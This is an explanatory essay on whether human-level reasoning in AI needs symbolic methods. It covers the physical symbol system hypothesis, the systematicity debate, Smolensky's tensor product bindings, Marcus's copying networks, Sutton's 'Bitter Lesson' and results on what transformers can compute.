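# Does human-level reasoning require symbolic AI? The evidence and the surveys of expert opinion

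## Symbolic AI, learned systems and what "needed" can mean

Symbolic AI applies explicit rules or algorithms to discrete symbols, as in logic, search, planning and theorem proving. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from data. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights, usually in a neural network (layers of simple units joined by weighted connections), until the outputs are right often enough. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are learned systems. Developers train them to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and reason in steps.

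Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether learning alone can produce reasoning as good as a person's or whether symbolic machinery is also needed. Systems that combine the two are called neurosymbolic. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because "symbolic", "human-level" and "needed" each have several meanings in this literature, so people who seem to contradict each other sometimes do not.

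### A small puzzle, solved twice

Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cy. Who is tallest?

A symbolic program stores two facts, taller(Ann, Bea) and taller(Bea, Cy), together with a rule:

taller(X, Y) and taller(Y, Z) → taller(X, Z)

X, Y and Z are variables, placeholders that can stand for anyone. The program sets X to Ann, Y to Bea and Z to Cy, finds both conditions among its facts, and adds a new fact, taller(Ann, Cy). Another rule picks out the person who is taller than everyone else, Ann. The rules don't depend on the names, and the first rule can be applied repeatedly to handle fifty people as well as three.

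A neural network contains no such line. It converts each word of the puzzle into a vector (a list of numbers), combines the vectors through many layers of weights, and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training compares each output with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the network gives "Ann" the highest probability. One has to test whether the same weights also give the right answer for fifty people, or for names that never occurred in training.

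d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, put this contrast in logical terms. A statement about every x is easy to reason with and hard to learn, because a learner would in theory have to meet every instance of x. In practice it has to generalise from a sample, and the generalisation may turn out wrong. The property that makes the height puzzle work, transitivity, is one that Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list among the hallmarks of logical reasoning. They infer that a solver separate from the LLM is unavoidable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of combining the two traditions.

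The puzzle could instead say that Bea only comes up to Ann's shoulder and that Cy has to look up to meet Bea's eye. The symbolic program can't use these sentences until somebody translates them into its notation, whereas a current LLM handles the new wording without difficulty. In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Noema*, the philosopher Browning and the deep learning pioneer LeCun call this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Rules for mathematics or logic are simple to program, but the world is ambiguous, and nobody managed to write rules for every pattern in it.

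The puzzle makes symbolic AI look more rigid than it is. As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out, symbolic AI is more than rules written by hand. Symbolic machine learning searches for rules that fit examples. From a few cases of mothers, fathers and grandparents, such a program can learn a definition of "ancestor" that covers family trees of any depth. Systems in both traditions can learn, but symbolic systems represent knowledge as discrete symbols and neural networks represent it as continuous numbers.

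### From the Logic Theorist to models that reason in steps

AI research began with symbolic systems. The 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) traces the earliest work to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1956. Later symbolic work produced planners, expert systems and the solvers that engineers still use to verify computer hardware and software.

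The most ambitious attempt to extend the method to everyday knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 feature in Scientific American, explains that Cyc's staff wrote common-sense statements in a formal language: a daughter is a child, people love their children, seeing someone you love makes you smile. An inference engine could then conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such axioms. Exceptions are a problem for this approach, since not all people love their children. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

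Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI, and critics wrote them off more than once. Browning and LeCun describe the history of neural networks as a series of obstacles overcome. The networks of the 1960s could not compute non-linear functions. Backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, solved that problem in the 1980s. Data and computing power remained scarce until 2012, when a network trained on graphics cards with ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures, beat all its competitors at recognising images. Self-supervised learning followed, in which the right answers come from the data themselves (the next word of a text, for example), so nobody has to label anything. That method produced GPT-3, an early LLM.

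In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised from such episodes, arguing that systems that use large amounts of computation for search and learning have repeatedly beaten systems into which people put their own insights. Advocates of pure learning often quote the essay, but it fits their position slightly awkwardly because search is a classic technique of symbolic AI. Sutton was criticising hand-built knowledge, which is only part of the symbolic tradition.

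Developers now train LLMs to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, which makes it harder to distinguish learned systems from symbolic ones. On the height puzzle, such a model might write that Ann is taller than Bea, that Bea is taller than Cy, and that Ann is therefore taller than Cy. This looks like the symbolic program's derivation, but a network produced it, and no rule forced the last line to follow from the first two.

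### Where the symbols can sit

In 2020, the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed sorting neurosymbolic systems into six types, ranging from ordinary deep learning with text as input and output to a still hypothetical network that does full symbolic reasoning internally. Others have since sorted them differently, and Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti conclude in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that no single scheme is generally accepted. For the question of what reasoning requires, it is enough to distinguish four places where the symbolic part can sit.

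**In the architecture.** Engineers can design a component that manipulates symbols and join it to a network. For example, the Go program AlphaGo paired networks with a search through possible moves. Both camps call this design symbolic, and it is the design the learned camp objects to. Training works by small adjustments, and a module that moves in discrete steps can't be adjusted this way. Marcus (2025) recounts in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, compared building hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could simply build an electric car.

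The camps disagree about how much ordinary program code should count as symbolic AI. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts the code around the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because its core is largely a big nest of if-then conditions. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed a related question, whether the code that implements a network makes it a hybrid, as "semantics". They have a point, because if any surrounding code were enough, every learned system run on a computer would be a hybrid, and the claim that reasoning needs symbols would be trivially true. Marcus does not go that far, and classes GPT-2, a 2019 model, as a pure LLM.

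**Symbolic methods can be used in the training data or the rewards.** A symbolic program can generate a million height puzzles with correct answers, or check a network's attempts and reward the good ones. Engineers can also write a logical rule into the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, to penalize the network whenever its output breaks the rule. The finished network runs without the program. Marcus counts training on the output of symbolic rules as a borrowing from the symbolic tradition. Browning and LeCun see learning from examples to manipulate symbols as what the neural approach has always promised.

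In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the point about data further. They argue that symbolic systems generate most of the material modern networks train on, and much of what people experience. In their view, symbols describe the problem a mind or network has to solve without specifying what happens inside it.

**In an external tool.** An LLM can translate the height puzzle into code, pass the code to an interpreter or solver, and read back the result. Marcus readily counts this as neurosymbolic and quotes the AI researcher François Chollet to the same effect. Kautz's project page, the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the whole subject as giving LLMs formal reasoning tools. Belle and Marcus are more careful. In a footnote, they call it a nuanced question whether a Python interpreter counts in the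 same way as a logic solver, and they don't answer it. The learned camp can reply that people use calculators too, and that a network that has learned when to use one is still a learned system. Browning and LeCun wrote before tool-calling became common, but their goal fits this reply, because they want the right symbol-using behaviour in the world, whatever happens inside the machine.

**Inside the network, through learning.** McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbols that engineers had not built into the networks. If a network just added up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. So the researchers tested a formula that multiplies the vector for each item (cats) by a vector for its role (subject) before adding up the products. When they replaced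 the networks' internal representations with the formula's output, behaviour changed little. They could also edit a representation so that "clever" described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor, and the network then behaved as if it had received the edited sentence. On GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, such edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time.

This result counts against the view, held by some cognitive scientists, that networks succeed without symbols. Others, who hold that networks can succeed only by implementing a symbol system, might claim it as support. McCoy and colleagues side with neither group, because the structure is real but approximate. Marcus, at least as Browning and LeCun describe his position, treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, and 90% would not impress someone who holds that view. For anyone who accepts learned symbols as symbols,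 "reasoning needs symbols" and "learning is enough" can both be true.

### Human-level, plausible and guaranteed

Human-level reasoning means drawing conclusions about as well as people do across a broad range of problems. This working definition leaves open whether "people" means typical adults or specialists, and whether they may use pencil and paper. The first open question on the AAAI panel's list is what exactly reasoning is.

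The panel firmly distinguishes sound formal reasoning, which guarantees correct conclusions given the knowledge it starts from, from all other reasoning, which it calls "merely plausible". The derivation that Ann is taller than Cy is guaranteed in this sense. If we knew only that Ann plays professional basketball and Cy is six years old, the same conclusion would be very likely but not guaranteed. The panel classes LLM reasoning as plausible, however remarkable the results.

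Logical inference guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that an inference can be correct within a model and still fail in reality because the model left something out. Cyc's smiling parent is an example.

Most human reasoning, like that of LLMs, is plausible reasoning, which does not guarantee its conclusions. The AAAI panel remarks that people find reasoning with guarantees difficult, and gives this as a good reason for having built machines to do it. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world distorts how both people and LLMs judge whether an argument is valid. So the lack of a guarantee does not show that a system reasons below human level. Showing that would also require evidence that the system makes more errors than people do.

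### Three claims in one word

The claim that AI needs symbolic methods may mean that no purely learned system could ever reason at human level. Browning and LeCun attribute this view to Marcus, who on their account thinks a system that lacks symbol manipulation at the start can never acquire it. Belle and Marcus conclude a little more mildly that neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress but insufficient by itself. A single counterexample would refute a claim of impossibility, and the failures of present models cannot prove it, because models have overcome many earlier barriers. But people would have to agree that the counterexample was purely learned, and the four places show how hard that would be.

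A weaker claim is that pure learning might achieve human-level reasoning, but only with impractical amounts of data, computing power or energy. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy at answering questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other. A hybrid with a symbolic reasoning step needed a tenth as many, and still reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports an experiment in which a hybrid used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy than the system it was compared with, though the hybrid was purpose-built for its task. People also learn language from far less data than LLMs do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, against trillions for an LLM. McCoy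 and colleagues, who found symbols emerging without being built in, allow that learning from so little data might require some built-in symbolic structure.

However, claims about what is practical go out of date. Sun argues that symbolic reasoning became central because computers were too weak to hold rich models of the world, and that the need for it shrinks as the models grow richer. The argument rests on history and a thought experiment about traffic lights, without measurements, but it does explain why estimates of what is practical depend so much on when they are made.

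The third claim is that symbolic parts make a system better or safer, whether or not it could reason without them. Sun accepts this claim but doubts that machines will keep needing symbols for their own computations. For example, self-driving cars that track one another's movements might not need traffic lights, but pedestrians and regulators still would, because people need something simple enough to inspect and enforce. Belle and Marcus want symbolic components for similar reasons, including to provide explanations and firm constraints in safety-critical uses.

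Attaching a solver does not guarantee these benefits. According to an abstract for a 2025 talk at ICFP/SPLASH, a gathering of programming-language researchers, the usual ad hoc ways of joining LLMs to symbolic algorithms lack the strong guarantees of the algorithms alone. The weak point is often translation. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, its answer looked right at first but actually said that the date was doing the touching. Current models translate far better, but a mistranslation can still produce a wrong answer. If a model renders "Bea is shorter than Ann" as taller(Bea, Ann), a solver asked who is taller will reason correctly from that false statement and name the wrong person.

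In the AAAI's survey, published in March 2025, 61.8% of participants estimated that human-level reasoning requires at least 50% symbolic techniques. Technical evidence bears on whether that estimate is right and on what the percentage could measure. A respondent who counts every call to a Python interpreter as symbolic and one who counts only built-in logic could give very different figures for the same system. The survey's design matters as much. The published summary does not define human-level reasoning or say how to measure a share of techniques, so the figure also reflects the answer options and who chose to respond.

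## Theoretical arguments for and against a symbolic requirement

The boldest argument that intelligence needs symbols at all comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built the Logic Theorist. They made it decades before the AAAI survey, in their lecture accepting the 1975 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces an evolving collection of expressions, or symbol structures. The symbols can be physical patterns of any kind, and the machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The model case is a memory address, which gives a program access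 to whatever is stored there. Some expressions designate processes, and the machine interprets these expressions by carrying out the processes. The definition also requires that a symbol can designate any expression, that expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and that the machine can hold a practically unlimited number of them.

The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised so as to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that any intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. By general intelligence they mean the scope of intelligence that people show. The argument runs roughly as follows:

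1. Programs that manipulate symbols already handle many tasks that call for intelligence, and the range keeps growing.
2. Programs of the same kind explain how people solve problems.
3. No other theory explains intelligent behaviour in comparable detail.
4. So symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence (from 1) and necessary for it (from 2 and 3).

Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, a short general law that evidence supports and could overturn, and did not think they had proved it. For the first premise, they cited programs such as those for chess, which had gone from just making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. For the second, they cited psychologists' records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. Those records supplied many of the ideas for the General Problem Solver, an early program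 meant to work in any domain.

The support for necessity has weakened the most. The rivals that Newell and Simon considered were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, and nobody had shown that the mechanisms of either would produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Learned systems now produce such behaviour in many tasks. The second premise doesn't establish necessity either, because even if people solve puzzles by manipulating symbols, other intelligent systems may not.

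A defender of the physical symbol system hypothesis can reply that an LLM is such a system. The definition of designation is broad enough to allow this, since a pattern of activity inside a network can make the network's behaviour depend on cats. But the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out that if every signal counts as a symbol, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence can be digitised, which hardly anyone in AI denies. A stricter reading, which enforces the further conditions, makes a more substantial claim, but an LLM that reasons well might refute it. Only the strict reading would give an engineer a reason to add a symbolic component.

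### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the strict reading more precise. They argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, which had become fashionable in the 1980s. They agreed with the connectionists that the mind represents the world, but disagreed about whether its representations have parts.

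They begin with language. Somebody who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like this. Nobody can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they build the argument on the claim that thought has it too:

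1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The only explanation on offer is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules, and that mental processes respond to this structure.
4. Representations in connectionist networks have no such parts.
5. So the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

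The fourth premise makes sense for the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, in which one node might stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John". The labels look related only to people who read them, and the architecture allows a network to have the first node without the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar argument about inference. A mind that can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q", yet one could build a network that draws only the first inference, or one that draws such inferences only from premises "acquired on Tuesdays". They also pointed out that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. Some connectionists had proposed that a word's representation changes with context but keeps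 a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had said what kind of resemblance would guarantee the conclusion.

A connectionist could choose to build only systematic networks, adding a node for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible but deny that it explains anything, because the theory must also identify the mechanism that makes every mind systematic. The only mechanism they knew of was a symbol system. This leads to their paper's best-known argument, a dilemma that the philosopher Brian McLaughlin restates in *Systematicity redux*. Either connectionism can't explain systematic thought and fails as a theory of the mind, or it explains systematic thought by implementing a symbol system and so offers no alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks that implement symbol systems.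 They note that a conventional computer is also a network of elements that excite one another, and it still runs symbolic programs.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn listed four options for connectionists. The first was to maintain that mental representations have no parts. The second was to accept parts but explain thinking as association between ideas, which ignores how the parts are arranged. The third was to treat networks as an implementation of a symbolic system. The fourth was to claim only that networks handle some mental processes, probably those that amount to statistical inference.

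Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires less symbolic machinery than readers often assume. They insist that a classical machine doesn't need to store its rules explicitly, because an engineer can wire them in, though the structure of the data that the rules transform must be explicit. The argument therefore supports structured representations and processes that use the structure, but not the hand-written rules of Cyc.

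Critics have attacked nearly every premise. Some reject the first, arguing that thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn believed. But the simplest cases, such as John and the girl, are hard to deny, and they are enough to support the argument. A subtler problem, with the third premise, is that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a grammar with one list of nouns for subjects and another for objects, and leave "the girl" off the first list. The program will then accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". A shared list of nouns would make the program systematic, but the programmer has to choose to write it that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism that enforces systematicity therefore applies to symbolic systems too.

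In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) disputed the fourth premise. They argued that several researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the most developed proposal for such networks.

### Smolensky's reply, in numbers

Adding up the word vectors in a sentence loses the information about who loves whom. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving each role in a structure its own vector. To bind an item, called a filler, to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds the bindings together to represent the whole structure.

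Suppose John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). Binding John to the lover role gives four products: 2×1, 2×1, 1×1 and 1×1.

| Binding or sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| John as lover | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| the girl as beloved | (1, −1, 3, −3) |
| **John loves the girl** (sum) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| the girl as lover | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| John as beloved | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
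| **The girl loves John** (sum) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

Adding only the vectors for John and the girl gives (3, 4) for both sentences. The sums of the bindings differ, so they distinguish the two thoughts.

The network can also recover the parts of a sentence from its vector. To find the lover in the first sentence, it splits the vector into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2). It multiplies each pair by the lover role, entry by entry, and adds the products, which gives 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 and 4×1 + (−2)×1 = 2. Dividing both results by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), which is John. The same procedure with the beloved role gives (1, 3), the girl.

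The division works this neatly because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the beloved role were (1, 0) instead, retrieving the lover in the same way would give John plus half of the girl, (2.5, 2.5). Smolensky proved that a network can still recover every filler exactly, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but it then needs a separately calculated vector to retrieve the filler of each role. Here, the vector (0, 1) retrieves the lover. If a network has to hold more roles than its size allows, the fillers gradually become harder to tell apart.

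The representation uses many units. If a filler takes 100 numbers and a role takes 10, one binding takes 1,000 units, and each level of nesting ("Bea thinks that John loves the girl") multiplies that total by ten.

Smolensky's vectors seem to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, because the same vector for John enters both sentences and a single operation puts it into either role. Smolensky did not accept that this meant the network merely implemented a symbolic program. He thought such a network would be as brittle as the program itself. He wanted the structured vectors to feed ordinary network processing instead, in which many soft constraints act at once. Discrete rules describe that processing only approximately.

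Fodor (1997) maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's connectionist explanation of systematicity still failed. He and McLaughlin had already objected that in a symbolic expression, the parts are physically present whenever the whole is. The written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John", but if a network represents John as (2, 1) and the sentence as (3, 1, 4, −2), the sentence's vector does not contain John's. John's vector can be computed from it, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part that isn't there cannot cause anything, so it can't explain why thought is systematic.

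This may be a serious point for a theory of the mind, but it matters less for AI. If a network's later layers reliably recover John, the network has the ability an engineer wants, wherever philosophers locate the causes. And if the dilemma's second horn is right, a network can contain a working symbol system, so there is no obvious need to add a separate one.

Smolensky did not show in 1990 that a network would learn to use such representations without help, and he doubted that the learning methods of the time were powerful enough. The formula that McCoy and colleagues later fitted to trained networks has exactly this form, and its approximate success suggests that training can produce much of the structure. It also suggests an answer to the demand for a mechanism. If a network has limited capacity and must predict sentences in which any noun can fill either role, one reusable vector for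 John uses less of that capacity than two unrelated ones.

### A network that copies even numbers

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus turned from what networks can represent to what they learn from training. The book argues that minds have operations over variables, structured representations, and a way of distinguishing individuals from kinds. Its best-known demonstration concerns the simplest operation over a variable, f(x) = x, which returns its input.

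Shown that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100 and 1110 with 1110, most people say that 1111 goes with 1111. The examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, but people hardly notice. Marcus trained networks on examples like these and found that they typically gave 1110 for 1111.

The reason lies in how the weights change. Take a network with one input unit and one output unit for each of the four digits, and a weight for every connection between them. After each example, the standard training rule changes a weight by

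change = learning rate × error of the output unit × value of the input unit

The last input is 0 in every training example, so training never changes the weights leaving it. The correct last output is also always 0, so the other weights leading to it settle on values that produce 0. Given 1111, the network gets the first three digits right but outputs 0 for the last. Adding a middle layer of units doesn't help, because the weights from the last input to that layer don't change either.

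As an argument for symbols, this becomes:

1. People extend a rule such as "the output is the input" to cases outside the range they have seen.
2. Networks trained in the standard way do not, because they learn about each unit separately.
3. To extend the rule, a system needs an operation that applies to a variable, whatever its value.
4. So a system that generalises as people do needs operations over variables.

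The rules "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and then write 0" fit the training examples equally well, so the network has not made a logical mistake. The second rule would be the right one if the task were to round numbers down to an even number. Marcus argues that people strongly prefer the first rule, and that a machine meant to reason like a person should too. In his experiments, seven-month-old babies distinguished patterns such as ABA and ABB in syllables they had never heard, which suggested that the preference starts early.

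Whether a network shares it depends heavily on details such as how digits are encoded and whether the output units have a bias. Suppose the digits 0 and 1 are encoded as −1 and +1. The last input is then never 0, so its weights change during training. A simple linear output unit can learn to turn −1 into −1 with a weight of 1, which also turns +1 into +1 at the test. If all weights start at zero and the network trains on all eight even numbers, it learns to copy odd numbers perfectly. But most networks also give each output unit an adjustable constant, called a bias. Training then produces a weight of ½ and a bias of −½. The unit gives −½ − ½ = −1 for the digit used in training and ½ − ½ = 0 for the new one, which is exactly halfway between the two possible answers.

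Other changes also help. If a single unit represents the whole number as a quantity, the network needs only a weight of 1, and after learning it from 2, 4 and 6 it will copy 7. If the designer makes all four digits share one weight, whatever the network learns about copying the first three applies to the fourth. Including just a few odd numbers in training also makes the weights from the last digit start to change.

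Marcus anticipated much of this. In the book he distinguishes networks that give each variable one unit from networks that spread a variable over several units, and the failure occurs in the second group. He can also say that sharing weights amounts to building in an operation over a variable, because the designer has decided to treat every digit the same way. That seems right, and it makes the argument harder to use against learned systems in general. His target was the standard multilayer networks that many psychologists then favoured.

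LLMs use a different architecture, the transformer, introduced in 2017. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, and its attention mechanism can carry a vector from one position to another regardless of what the vector stands for. This is close to what copying a variable requires. But if a word never occurred in training, its vector still has its initial random values, and the network has learned nothing about it, just as Marcus's network had learned nothing about the last digit. LLMs mostly avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, though behavioural tests are needed to show how well this works.

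d'Avila Garcez and Lamb use the same function to make a more modest case. Once somebody knows that a complicated network has learned f(x) = x, they argue, it makes more sense to compute the function symbolically, because the symbolic version is exact and works for any x. They give a harder example too. Unification, the procedure that finds which values make two logical expressions match, is efficient as a symbolic algorithm and notoriously difficult to build into a network. These are good reasons to prefer symbols for some jobs, and they fall short of showing that reasoning is impossible without them.

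### The bitter lesson

A newer argument for symbolic AI is based on the failures of neural networks. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) argue that the problems of deep learning have been "stubbornly difficult to fix using neural networks alone" and that solving them will require symbolic AI alongside networks. They find it paradoxical that a machine that relies on millions of correct multiplications internally can get a multiplication wrong. Their examples are from models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. This kind of argument weakens each time a newer model overcomes the failures it cites.

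Richard Sutton reads the history in the opposite way. Step by step, the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" is this:

1. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, and researchers should expect it to go on falling.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short run, but in the long run its progress levels off.
3. General methods that can use ever more computation, namely search and learning, keep improving.
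4. So researchers should build in the general methods and leave out what people think they know about the subject.

The evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

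It is impressive that Sutton's four cases all had the same outcome, but he chose them himself. Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning methods still depended on human ingenuity. For example, the networks that won in computer vision recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to, using the same weight sharing that makes the copying network work. The first premise is a forecast that computation will keep getting cheaper, and the lesson would lose force if it didn't. Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is advice about how to do research, based on a prediction about which methods will win. It leaves open what those methods will consist of.

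Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are a good example of the bitter lesson he described in his 2019 essay. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs do use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake LLMs, and that would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

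Supporters of symbolic AI can also count search as part of their approach, since Newell and Simon devoted the second half of their lecture to it. According to their heuristic search hypothesis, a symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one of them is a solution. They held that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, and a simple generator, the legal moves. Nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try possibilities and evaluate them. No real machine can try them all, so Newell and Simon thought machines need heuristics, rules of thumb about which possibilities to try first.

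Sutton would agree with almost all of this. In the early programs, people wrote the heuristics that guided the search. AlphaGo kept the search over discrete moves, but its networks learned the heuristics. Unlike Cyc, a general-purpose search procedure or proof checker contains very little knowledge about any particular subject, and it gets more useful as computation gets cheaper, so by Sutton's own criterion it ought to do well.

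Proponents of learned systems reply that developers don't have to build search in if a model can learn to search. An LLM that writes out an attempt, detects a mistake and tries something else is generating and testing candidates without a separate search program. Whether a network can learn to search is partly a mathematical question.

### What transformers can compute

A transformer turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer updates every vector using information from other vectors, and after the last layer the network outputs one token. The number of layers is fixed when the model is built, so a single pass has the same number of consecutive steps for a short problem as for a long one.

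One question is how a neural network with a hundred layers could do a task that seems to need a thousand steps in sequence. An example is working out the final order of five coloured cups in a row after a thousand swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on). The obvious method is to make one swap at a time, so each step depends on the one before.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, it can do no more in one pass than circuits in a class called TC⁰, whose depth stays fixed however long the input is. The cups problem is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve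 the cups problem for lists of every length in a single pass.

The phrase "of every length" matters because the theorem is about what happens as problems grow without limit. It doesn't show that a particular model fails on a particular problem. A quicker way to work out the order is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, doing each round in parallel. A thousand swaps then take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty, so a hundred layers could be enough for any list that a model will ever read.

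Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit in a different way. The model can write the new order of the cups after each swap, so the next pass only needs to look up the last order and the next swap. The number of consecutive steps then grows with the length of the answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, suitably designed transformers can solve the cups problem and every other task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, say), these transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of feasible computation.

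These results concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them even when they do. A clear example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits has an odd number of 1s. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that computes parity in a single pass for strings of any length. Yet transformers trained on examples of strings and answers have persistent trouble learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so the output has to be sensitive to every digit. Hahn and Rofin proved that weights with this property occupy isolated points among all the possible weights. Training moves in small steps towards lower error, so it is unlikely to land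 on such a point or stay there.

Written steps help with this problem too. For 10110, the model can write the running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit, and this function is easy to learn. Training still has to teach the model to write such steps, through worked examples or rewards for correct answers.

The gap between what a network can do and what it learns also limits an argument on the neurosymbolic side. Tran and colleagues describe a procedure that translates any formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", into a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. The network's lowest-energy states are exactly the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. This proves that a network can reason logically without a separate logic engine. But a translation algorithm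 put the logic into the weights, and the proof gives no reason to expect that training on raw data would do the same. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb add that networks like those of 2020 could represent propositional logic but only fragments of the richer logic that has variables and "for every x".

The limits on a single pass don't show that human-level reasoning needs separate symbolic parts, because there are other ways around those limits. The same network can take more steps, as in the cups example, or a designer can add layers or run the same layers repeatedly. The limit also isn't specific to networks, since a circuit of logic gates with a fixed depth faces a similar one. The cups problem requires enough consecutive steps, and both traditions can provide them. People also do badly on long problems at a single glance. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves mention that pencil and paper improve people's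 performance, and they treat this as a matter of memory, with no bearing on what a person knows.

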